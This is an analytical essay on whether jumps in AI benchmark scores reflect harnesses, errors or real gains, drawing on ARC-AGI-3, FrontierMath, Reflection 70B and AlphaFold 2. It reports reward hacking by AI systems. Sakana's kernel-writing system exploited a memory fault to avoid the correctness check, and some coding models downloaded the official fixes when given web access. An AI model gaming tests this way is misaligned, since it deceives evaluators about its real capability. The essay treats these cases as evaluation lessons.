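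The two tests differed in more than the harness:

| | ARC Prize's test | NVIDIA's test |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Semi-private set, which ARC Prize does not publish | 25 public games |
| Harness | A generic one without tools | AVO |
| Reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before acting) | High | A different setting |
| Score | 30.2% | 100% |

In the announcement's subtitle, NVIDIA credits AVO with raising Opus 5 from "a 30% model baseline to 100%". Further down, it warns that the two numbers do not directly measure what AVO contributed.

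The effect of the different games can be estimated. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness at High effort, a figure calculated from ARC Prize's published results. About ten of the 70 points therefore came from the choice of games. The other 59 came from some mixture of the harness, the effort setting and any advantage from the games being public. ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier. An earlier Claude model scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

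A perfect score on the public games cannot show how a system would do on games that neither the model nor its developers have seen, and ARC Prize requires success on such games to beat the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the public games, so solutions could have entered a model's training data. Developers can also keep adjusting a harness until it works on the 25 public games. Towards AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that a Duke University team built for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An entrant in ARC Prize's own competition also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

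Such tuning is probably not the main reason for AVO's score, because much simpler harnesses scored nearly as high. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one by the developer Jeremy Berman. Berman gave Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened, but no code or carefully designed prompt for these games. The model started each game from scratch, without internet access, and wrote 269 programs, including working simulators of nine games. It scored 96.2% for a total of about $540. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from letting the model use a computer and keep a record, rather than from anything specific to AVO.

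Han and colleagues measured what each part of a harness adds. They started from ARC Prize's harness and added one feature at a time, always with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness, showing the grid as text | 13.3% |
| The grid as a picture instead | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, which the model summarizes when it gets too long | 65.8% |
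| Two files for the model's notes | 70.1% |
| A store of every past picture, which the model can search and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact color values for selected points | 99.0% |

The benefit of a feature depends on which other features are present. Pictures seem to matter most, since they add 34 points, but putting the text grid back into the finished harness hardly changed the score. This is probably because a text grid takes up about 13 times as much of the model's working memory as a picture, which matters most in a harness that deletes old material to make room.

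### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI had already complained about that deletion in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company explained that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

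ARC Prize chose a plain harness to expose models' weaknesses and treat all models alike. According to The Decoder, after OpenAI's post, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, and asked everyone to report settings and costs clearly.

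ARC Prize then ran the comparison that NVIDIA's announcement lacked. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September, tested OpenAI's next model on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
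|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At High effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points instead of 37. The adapter run cost less than half as much because the model kept its earlier reasoning and didn't have to repeat it, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher score.

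Effort also mattered much less with the adapter. From Medium to Max effort, the score rose by 24 points under the Standard harness and by 0.2 under the adapter, where there was almost no room left to improve. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set the effort to none.

This result makes the AVO score more believable. Changing the harness can add 45 points on games that are not public, with the same model and the same effort, so a gain of 59 points does not require leaked or specially prepared games. But the result doesn't confirm AVO's 100%, because ARC Prize's comparison used a different model and harness and didn't test AVO on the semi-private games. It also doesn't show whether AVO's supervisor helps, since the Provider Adapter has none.

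### Dividing a jump between model and harness

The number that spread after Astra's release was 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a jump of 92 points. TNW, which had printed the comparison itself, later noted that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. Dividing such a jump requires four scores, one for each model in each harness. Here is an invented example:

| | Old harness | New harness |
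|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 80% |

Someone who sees only the first and last scores sees a jump of 60 points. There is no single true way to divide those points between the model and the harness, because the correct calculation depends on which one the evaluator changes first. If the model changes first, it seems to add 15 points and the harness 45. If the harness changes first, it seems to add 10 points and the model 50.

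It is more informative to report three parts. The new model alone adds 15 points, the new harness alone adds 10, and the remaining 35 appear only when the two are combined. Statisticians call this last part the interaction:

interaction = 80 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 35

An interaction like this could arise if the new harness provides a file for notes and only the new model writes notes accurate enough to rely on. Averaging the two orders would attribute 32.5 points to the model and 27.5 to the harness, but that split is only a convention. It would mislead a customer who buys the new model but keeps the old harness, because that customer will gain only 15 points.

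The interaction is also harder to measure than any single score. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of three points, the interaction has a standard error of six points. An apparent interaction of ten points could then be due to chance.

For Astra, three of the four scores are available on the semi-private set:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Probably below 38% |
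| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The estimate in the remaining cell is based on OpenAI's 38.3%, which came from similar settings on the easier public games. The new model adds 55 points with the Standard harness and probably more than 61 with the adapter. It therefore accounts for more than half of the 92 points whichever change is counted first, so the jump was real, although the widely shared comparison exaggerated it. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change".

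Astra's measured lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on the harness even if all four scores were known. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99% on the public games with Han and colleagues' harness. With that much help from the harness, the two models might score almost the same, because neither could exceed 100%. Part of Astra's advance is that it needs less help to play well.

### How much harnesses usually matter

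In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that had already produced large gains without any new training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. They used published results, rather than new experiments, to estimate how much more training compute would have improved the score as much as each technique did. For most techniques, they estimated that matching the gain would take more than five times the compute, and for some more than twenty times.

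Early scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, show the same pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores for GPT-4o ranging from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the harness, so a chart that mixed harnesses could show a jump of 15 points with no new model. New models also raised scores considerably within one harness, from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* avoids mixing harnesses in its default chart. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it retested the main models and now leaves the earlier results out of that chart.

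More recent measurements find smaller effects between mature harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then reran the same combinations to see how much scores vary by chance. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning a single harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

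In one exception, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with a Qwen model, mainly because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. In another, it scored 14 points higher than one of them with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026) also reports that the better harness for scientific work varies by model.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harness differed by 5 to 9.5 points, but for Qwen3.8-27B they differed by 39. It scored 25.9 in a harness called Goose, although its own average and Goose's average together would predict about 50. Testing Goose with another model could not have revealed this harmful interaction between model and harness. Each combination ran only once, so the smaller gaps may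 be partly chance.

Models usually matter more than harnesses in these data. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across many benchmarks, the range between models is 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Strong models may also depend less on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that elaborate harnesses generally help weaker models more, although some models seem too weak to use them.

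These single-digit differences are compatible with Astra's 45-point gain. All three of Liu and Han's harnesses let a model run commands and keep a history of its work, so they differ mostly in refinements. ARC Prize's Standard harness withheld the memory of earlier reasoning, which the task required. A faulty connection between a harness and the benchmark can lower a score even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

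A switch between two mature coding harnesses is therefore unlikely to explain a 24-point jump for most models, though it becomes a likely explanation if the old harness lacked memory, a tool or enough time. A harness can also raise a score illegitimately. When Liu and Han's early runs allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs.

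### Whether a harness jump is an error

Crediting the model with a harness's gain is an error, and it matters most for forecasts. Preserving a model's reasoning can produce a large gain only once, so a forecaster who extended the 92-point jump would be expecting the same improvement again. Later improvements to a harness may add little. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness, tested with a fixed model, brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use.

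The high score is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what people can do with a model today, because any developer can switch on the settings that ARC Prize used for Astra. On this view, the earlier, lower score was the misleading one. Opus 5 did not improve between 24 July and Berman's test three weeks later. It could already play these games when ARC Prize published 30.2%, and the jump to 96.2% on the public set reflects the discovery of that ability. The difference is a very large elicitation gap, and anyone who had treated the July score as a limit on the model's ability would have been badly wrong.

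The usual reply is that a strong enough harness can supply the reasoning itself. Towards AI reports Chollet's view that if engineers must write a new strategy for every game, the intelligence is in the scaffolding. This objection applies to the Duke harness, which failed as soon as the game changed. It applies much less to Berman's, which contained no strategy, or to the Provider Adapter, which only preserves the model's earlier reasoning. The cases differ in whether the harness contains knowledge of the test, and trying new games can reveal this.

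Even a gain that holds up on new games may be narrow. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' broad index when it came out, the same as the model it replaced. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was real under both harnesses, but the model did not improve as much at most other work.

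## When doubters were right and when they were wrong

Several disputes over surprising AI results have ended. Later checks showed that the doubters were right in three of the seven cases below, partly right in one and wrong in three.

### Three claims that collapsed quickly

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a language model his team had made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The model drafted an answer, checked it for mistakes, and wrote a corrected version. According to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*, the team claimed unprecedented scores, including over 99% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

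Doubt was reasonable from the first day. A small team had apparently produced record scores with a technique that was not entirely new and training data that, by Shumer's account, took only hours to generate. A score above 99% is also suspicious on any test whose answer key may contain mistakes, since a model that answers correctly loses points wherever the key is wrong.

The Decoder (2024) reported that the developers had used a program called LLM Decontaminator to check for overlap between the model and the test questions. This check could have exposed leaked answers, but not a fault in the code that calculated the scores.

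Outside researchers then ran the model themselves and got results that did not match the announced ones. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024) reports that Shumer promised an explanation five days after the launch. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, admitted that the scores had not been reproducible. His full account took nearly a month. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report*, he found that a bug in the original benchmarking code had raised several of the published scores, and he still could not reproduce all the results.

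A faulty test also misled the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that the new kernels ran up to 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual kernels in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

An automatic search for fast programs is especially likely to find flaws in its own test, because a program that skips the calculation is faster than one that performs it. Suppose a test runs the original program first, then gives the new program a block of memory that still contains the original's result. A new program that does nothing would pass almost instantly, because the correct answer is already there.

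Outsiders could run Sakana's kernels, and they found the problem within the week. Kowatek's news report *Sakana walks back claims* describes one user who measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, noticed that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got wildly different figures, which was a warning sign. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it avoid the check for correctness. The company apologized and repaired the test. The reported speed-up was wrong here too, although Clark still considered some of the results impressive.

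The number in the third claim was correct. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that records which are open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that in October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

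Bloom corrected this almost at once. GPT-5 had found solutions to the ten problems, but they were in papers published by other people that Bloom had not known about. According to The Decoder, "open" on the website means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Searching a large and scattered literature is a useful skill, but it is much weaker evidence of mathematical ability than ten new proofs would have been.

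### A claim that was partly right

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

People already had a reason to distrust the higher figure, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. But a developer's access to problems doesn't show that it trained its model on them, and other differences between the two tests could account for the gap.

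Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing power for each problem, or tested different problems. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The models may also have differed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* cites a post by the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release and described the public version as a different model.

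The choice of problems probably does not explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among the later 290, a model that solved those 45 and none of the new problems would still score about 16%, while a score of 10% means only 29 correct answers. In that case, at least part of the difference must come from the model, the harness or the computing power.

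BusinessGhana also notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI had published a result close to what users later got, but most people remembered the higher one. The 25% may well have been correct for the system OpenAI tested. People were wrong to expect it from the released model under ordinary conditions, much as they later credited GPT-6 Astra with the part of its ARC-AGI-3 gain that came from the harness. The mistake took about four months to discover because outsiders could not test o3 until OpenAI released it.

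### A protein structure that nobody could have leaked

Doubters were wrong about AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and determining that structure in a laboratory can take years. In a contest called CASP, held every two years, research groups predict structures from the sequence of amino acids alone. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest's main safeguards as blind testing and independent assessors. Competitors predict structures that laboratories have not yet published, and the assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

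CASP scores a predicted protein structure from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the real one. According to Blopig, a blog on protein research, a score of about 60 means that the overall fold is roughly right, and above 80 even the side chains, the small groups attached to the main chain, begin to look right. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, which was a jump by the field's own standards. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, an essay by a specialist, judged that DeepMind's 2018 entry was faster than usual but still within the expectations of academic progress, while the 2020 result was very different.

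Some experts suspected that DeepMind had seen the answers. The crystallographer van Raaij (2020) wrote, half-jokingly, about wondering on the day of the news whether the team had had access to unpublished structures. The organizers had also worried about cheating. According to a news report quoted by the blogger Hasnain, the biologist Andrei Lupas therefore set an extra test with a protein whose structure his group had failed to determine in ten years.

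The test worked because Lupas had X-ray data for a protein but had not solved its structure. X-rays scattered by a protein crystal produce a pattern that contains only part of the information needed to calculate the structure. An accurate prediction can supply the missing part, and the pattern calculated from the structure then fits the measured one, which does not happen with a badly wrong prediction. Lupas could therefore check DeepMind's prediction against the data, and DeepMind could not have stolen the answer because nobody had it.

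AlphaFold 2 produced a detailed structure, and within half an hour Lupas's group had fitted it to the X-ray data. Lupas presented the case at the CASP14 meeting on 30 November (*Archaeal Transmembrane Receptor Af1503*, 2020), the same day the organizers issued their press release, so the check was complete by the time most people heard about the jump.

The suspected fault was leaked structures, but this test showed that AlphaFold 2 could succeed without them on a protein whose structure specialists had failed to determine. One protein cannot verify a whole set of scores, but this test and the blind tests on many other proteins together left little reason to doubt the result. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the computed structures rivaled experimental ones in accuracy.

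### Mathematics in the year after the Erdős mistake

When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
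|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | about 2 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, revised version | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Anyone who remembered o3 had reasons to be suspicious. OpenAI had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, and every named model in the table is from OpenAI. The test conditions also varied. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, because requests through the usual harness kept timing out.

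Epoch AI had kept the other 20 problems to itself, which made it possible to test for leakage. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of OpenAI's 28 problems and 50% of the held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro showed the same pattern, with 25% and 55%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The held-out problems may be easier, and Epoch AI did not find the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant. Still, leakage would produce the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the whole private set, so it solved at least 19 of the 20 held-out problems.

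The benchmark had many errors, which makes the last step in the table harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the revision of 12 June 2026, which dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 Tier 4 problems, including the public ones, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 were marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on the old version.

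The repair could therefore account for only part of the rise from 38% to 97.6%. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had solved all 12 corrected problems and been marked wrong under the old answer key, adding those to its 18 successes would give 30 out of 41, or 73%. That is still 24 points below GPT-6 Astra, and the repair's real effect was probably much smaller.

Other tests also found an improvement in mathematics. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in Epoch AI's mathematics index. In October 2026, First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave systems ten problems and 24 hours without human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymized proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems at a total cost of $36, and a harness built on it solved nine (First Proof, 2026). A fault in FrontierMath's answer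 key could not have raised those grades.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The first failure was a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Two others depended on that manuscript, and OpenAI withdrew all three the day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

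A year earlier, skeptics would naturally have suspected that the model had found the results in old papers or written proofs that only looked convincing. This time, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A person then has to check only that the formal statement matches the original problem. In one 199-page manuscript, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A skeptic needs to read only the formal statement, which is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. An outsider has repeated the computer check.

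The mathematician Benjamin Friedman expresses a different kind of reservation in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority, and argues that nobody knows a theorem to be true in the fullest sense until they have studied the proof. That is a reason to read the proofs, but it does not make errors in them more likely.

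Doubters also questioned how the results were selected. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in the summer, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI supplied that number in October. Leech and colleagues put it at about 4,000, so the model made some progress on 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. The doubters were right to want this figure, which is needed to estimate how the model would do on a new problem, but failures on other problems do not make the proofs less valid.

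The main dispute has moved from whether the results are correct to how OpenAI presents them. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers an argument over academic norms, in which OpenAI promised small updates to a paper. First Proof judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. These complaints concern how much credit earlier mathematicians deserve, which was also the problem with the Erdős claim, although in that case the proofs already existed in full.

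### What an observer could have seen beforehand

The table gives the outcome of each dispute.

| Claim | Doubters | What settled it | Time needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B: over 99% on GSM8K | Right | Outside tests, then the developers' post-mortem | Five days to nearly a month | Wrong number |
| Sakana: kernels 10 to 100 times as fast | Right | Outsiders ran the kernels | Within a week | Wrong number |
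| GPT-5: ten open Erdős problems solved | Right | The website's owner recognized published solutions | A few days at most | Right number, wrong cause |
| o3: over 25% on FrontierMath | Partly right | Epoch AI tested the released model | About four months | Probably a right number that did not carry over to the released model |
| AlphaFold 2: median score of 92.4 | Wrong | Blind testing and an unsolved protein | Done before the announcement | None found |
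| GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on Tier 4 | Wrong | Held-out problems and other mathematics tests | Within about a month | None found, though repairs added to the rise |
| OpenAI: results on 372 open problems | Mostly wrong | Computer-checked proofs and outside readers | Immediately for the checked proofs | Three manuscripts withdrawn |

Outside access mainly affected how long mistakes lasted. The o3 discrepancy took months to appear because the model was not public, while Sakana's error came out in days. Access did not predict which claims were true. Anyone could download Reflection 70B, run Sakana's kernels or look up the Erdős papers, and all three claims were false. Most of the doubts about the 722 manuscripts were unfounded, although nobody outside OpenAI could use the model behind them.

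Easily checked output, such as a kernel that can be timed or a mathematical reference that can be read, also helped only after somebody had checked it. The AlphaFold 2 score and the computer-checked proofs had already passed a demanding check when the public heard about them. Reflection 70B and the CUDA Engineer had passed only their developers' own tests, and the faults were in those tests.

Whether a jump had a plausible cause was somewhat more informative. AlphaFold 2 came from a group that had already done very well in 2018, and GPT-6 Astra followed a series of models that had each improved on Tier 4. Reflection 70B's enormous claimed gain supposedly came from a modest change to an existing model. But people can invent a plausible cause for almost any score. In September 2024, many readers found self-correction a reasonable explanation for Reflection 70B's results. OpenAI's new training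 methods made a real advance by o3 plausible, but they didn't establish that the released model would score 25%.

The cases where doubters were right differed most clearly from those where they were wrong in whether the result agreed with other evidence. AlphaFold 2 did well consistently across proteins, and GPT-6 Astra's result was in line with its scores on held-out problems and other tests. Sakana's two benchmark runs gave conflicting results, and OpenAI's own figure for o3 was lower than the one in the headlines. Both conflicts were visible in the developers' results before anyone else had run tests. No independent results supported the claim about Reflection 70B, although on the first day there had been no time to produce any.

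These patterns come from seven well-known cases and could differ in a larger sample. Some doubts were also only partly right. In the spring 2026 dispute over time horizons, skeptics had good reason to distrust one estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but the acceleration they questioned was real.

### Why remembered cases give no error rate

Three errors in seven cases would be an error rate of 43%, but that figure isn't a reliable base rate because people remember these cases for their drama. They remember a false claim that ended in an apology, or an implausible one that survived an accusation of cheating. When a model beats the trend and a second laboratory gets the same score, few people remember it a year later.

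Suppose observers see 100 striking results, of which five are errors. If they remember 80% of the errors and 5% of the real gains, they will recall an average of four errors and 4.75 real gains. Errors then make up about 46% of the results they remember but only 5% of all the results.

The rate also depends on what counts as a case. OpenAI's release is one case in the table, but counting its manuscripts separately gives three withdrawals in 722, or 0.4%. That figure includes only errors found in the first day. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they describe as normal in advanced mathematics. A gap that a paper's author can close is not an error in the same sense as a kernel that never does the calculation.

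Limiting the list to settled disputes distorts it further. One clear fault can refute a claim in an afternoon, but confirming a claim may take months of tests, so a list compiled soon after a group of announcements would include too many claims that proved wrong. It would also leave out cases that are still partly unexplained, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall in the rankings and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

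An unbiased error rate would require a list of striking results drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, with every result checked the same way. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, apply this idea to mathematics. They argue that publicized solutions to open problems are not a systematic study of what AI can do. Their benchmark fixes 68 open Erdős problems in advance, gives every model $300 per problem, and accepts only proofs in Lean. It counts the failures that announcements leave out, although it measures how often models succeed rather than how often claims are false.

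### How a rule from 2025 could mislead in 2026

After the Erdős mistake, it was sensible to assume that an AI credited with solving an open problem had probably found an old solution. Olson (2025) drew a broader lesson in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, calling the episode the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Within a year, AI models had solved many open problems with new proofs.

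The rule of dismissing every announcement failed because the base rate of correct ones changed. Suppose that in one year developers announce 20 AI solutions to open problems, and only one is correct. An observer who dismisses them all is right 95% of the time. The next year, developers again announce 19 false solutions, but they also announce 100 real ones. The share of errors falls to 16%, although the developers are no more careful than before, and an observer who still dismisses every announcement is wrong about 84% of them.

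Mathematics has changed about that fast. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts that Bloom used ChatGPT to write the code for the Erdős website at a time when working with a language model on the mathematics itself seemed a distant possibility. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved about two of the 68 problems (3%) in a benchmark that Bloom helped create, and the other four systems solved none. Bloom had chosen those problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty.

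That 3% is also a reason not to replace the old rule with its opposite. The same model had solved 97.6% of Tier 4, but anyone who concluded that AI could now solve most hard mathematical problems would have been badly wrong about the Erdős problems. Tier 4 problems have known answers and take a specialist hours or days, while everyone who had tried the Erdős problems had failed. The success of computer-checked proofs also doesn't make it safer to trust a claim like Sakana's, which relies on the developers' own test of correctness.

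## Checks that tell error from gain, and acting before they are done

The disputes over Reflection 70B, AlphaFold 2 and the other settled cases ended when someone ran a check whose result depended on whether the gain was real. Anyone who sees a new jump can choose among six such checks. The quickest takes an afternoon, and the slowest can take months.

### Six checks in order of cost

| Check | Explanation it tests | Result if that explanation is right | Result if the model improved |
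|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the same settings | Luck | The score falls back toward the trend | The score stays high |
| Read transcripts | Faulty grading or cheating | Many passes contain wrong or forbidden work | The passes contain sound work |
| Rescore with partial credit | All-or-nothing scoring | The new score is on trend | The new score jumps too |
| Run the old model in the new harness | A better harness | The old model's score also rises | The old model's score hardly changes |
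| Use held-out questions | Leaked answers | The new model loses most of its lead | The new model keeps its lead |
| Have an outsider repeat the test | Faults or choices in the developer's set-up | The outsider gets a lower score | The outsider gets a similar score |

Rerunning the test takes only computing time. In the bookkeeping example, a 79 that came from luck would fall back toward 55. A rerun cannot reveal a leaked answer key or a broken grader, because it uses the same questions and grader. It can also raise a false alarm if the company that hosts the model has updated it since the first test. Testers can avoid this by requesting a dated version of the model.

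Reading transcripts takes a person's time, but even a small sample can reveal false passes. If 24 of the 79 passes are false, ten passes chosen at random will include at least one of them 98% of the time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual searches to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. These searches can still miss faults of a kind they don't look for. A transcript also may not show that a model remembered an answer, and written reasoning can look sound even if the model skipped the work.

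Rescoring takes little work if the tester kept the answers, but someone has to design the new rule. A smooth rise under partial credit suggests that the old rule produced the jump. A jump under both rules doesn't prove a real gain, since leaked answers would raise both scores. The check is most misleading when an analyst tries many rules and reports the one that gives the smoothest curve.

Holding the harness fixed requires another full test, with the old model in the new harness. If the old model's score rises from 50 to 74, most of the jump came from the harness. If it stays at 50, the harness may still help only the new model, and checking that requires testing both models in both harnesses. A fixed harness can also handicap a model that works better in another one. METR therefore tries out harnesses for each new model on a small separate set of tasks, which gives a better estimate of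 what the model can do but a less direct comparison with earlier models.

Held-out questions take a lot of work to write. They may also be harder than the old ones, so the tester needs to give them to both releases. Suppose the sixth release falls from 79 on the old questions to 60 on the new ones. If the fifth release falls from 50 to 48, leaked answers probably explain most of the sixth release's drop. If the fifth falls to 31 instead, the new questions are probably just harder.

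Even that comparison can mislead if the two sets test different kinds of work. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks generally changed models' time horizons by no more than about 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, probably because the model was good at the optimization problems among those tasks, although the fall looked like a sign of contamination.

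An outsider who repeats the test can catch faults that the developer never thought to look for, especially with independently written software. The main drawback is delay. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day but in practice take at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. An outsider may also get a low score by using the model badly, or repeat the developer's mistake by using the same grader.

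Outside tests usually differ from developers' figures by much less than 24 points. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) cites earlier research on 180 pairs of scores, which found that laboratories overstated their results by about 1.1 points on average. That average could still include a few very large errors, but routine exaggeration would not explain a large jump.

An observer with no particular suspicion can reasonably start with the check that takes the least work. Someone who already suspects leaked answers should go straight to testing the model on held-out questions, because the first three checks would probably give the same results whether or not the answers had leaked.

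### Predicting one score from others

An observer can also check a score without running anything, by comparing it with what the model's other scores would have predicted. In February 2026, before METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a forecaster used ten benchmarks to predict it. The forecaster combined them into a single capability score, in the same way as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted a line relating that score to the time horizons of eight earlier models.

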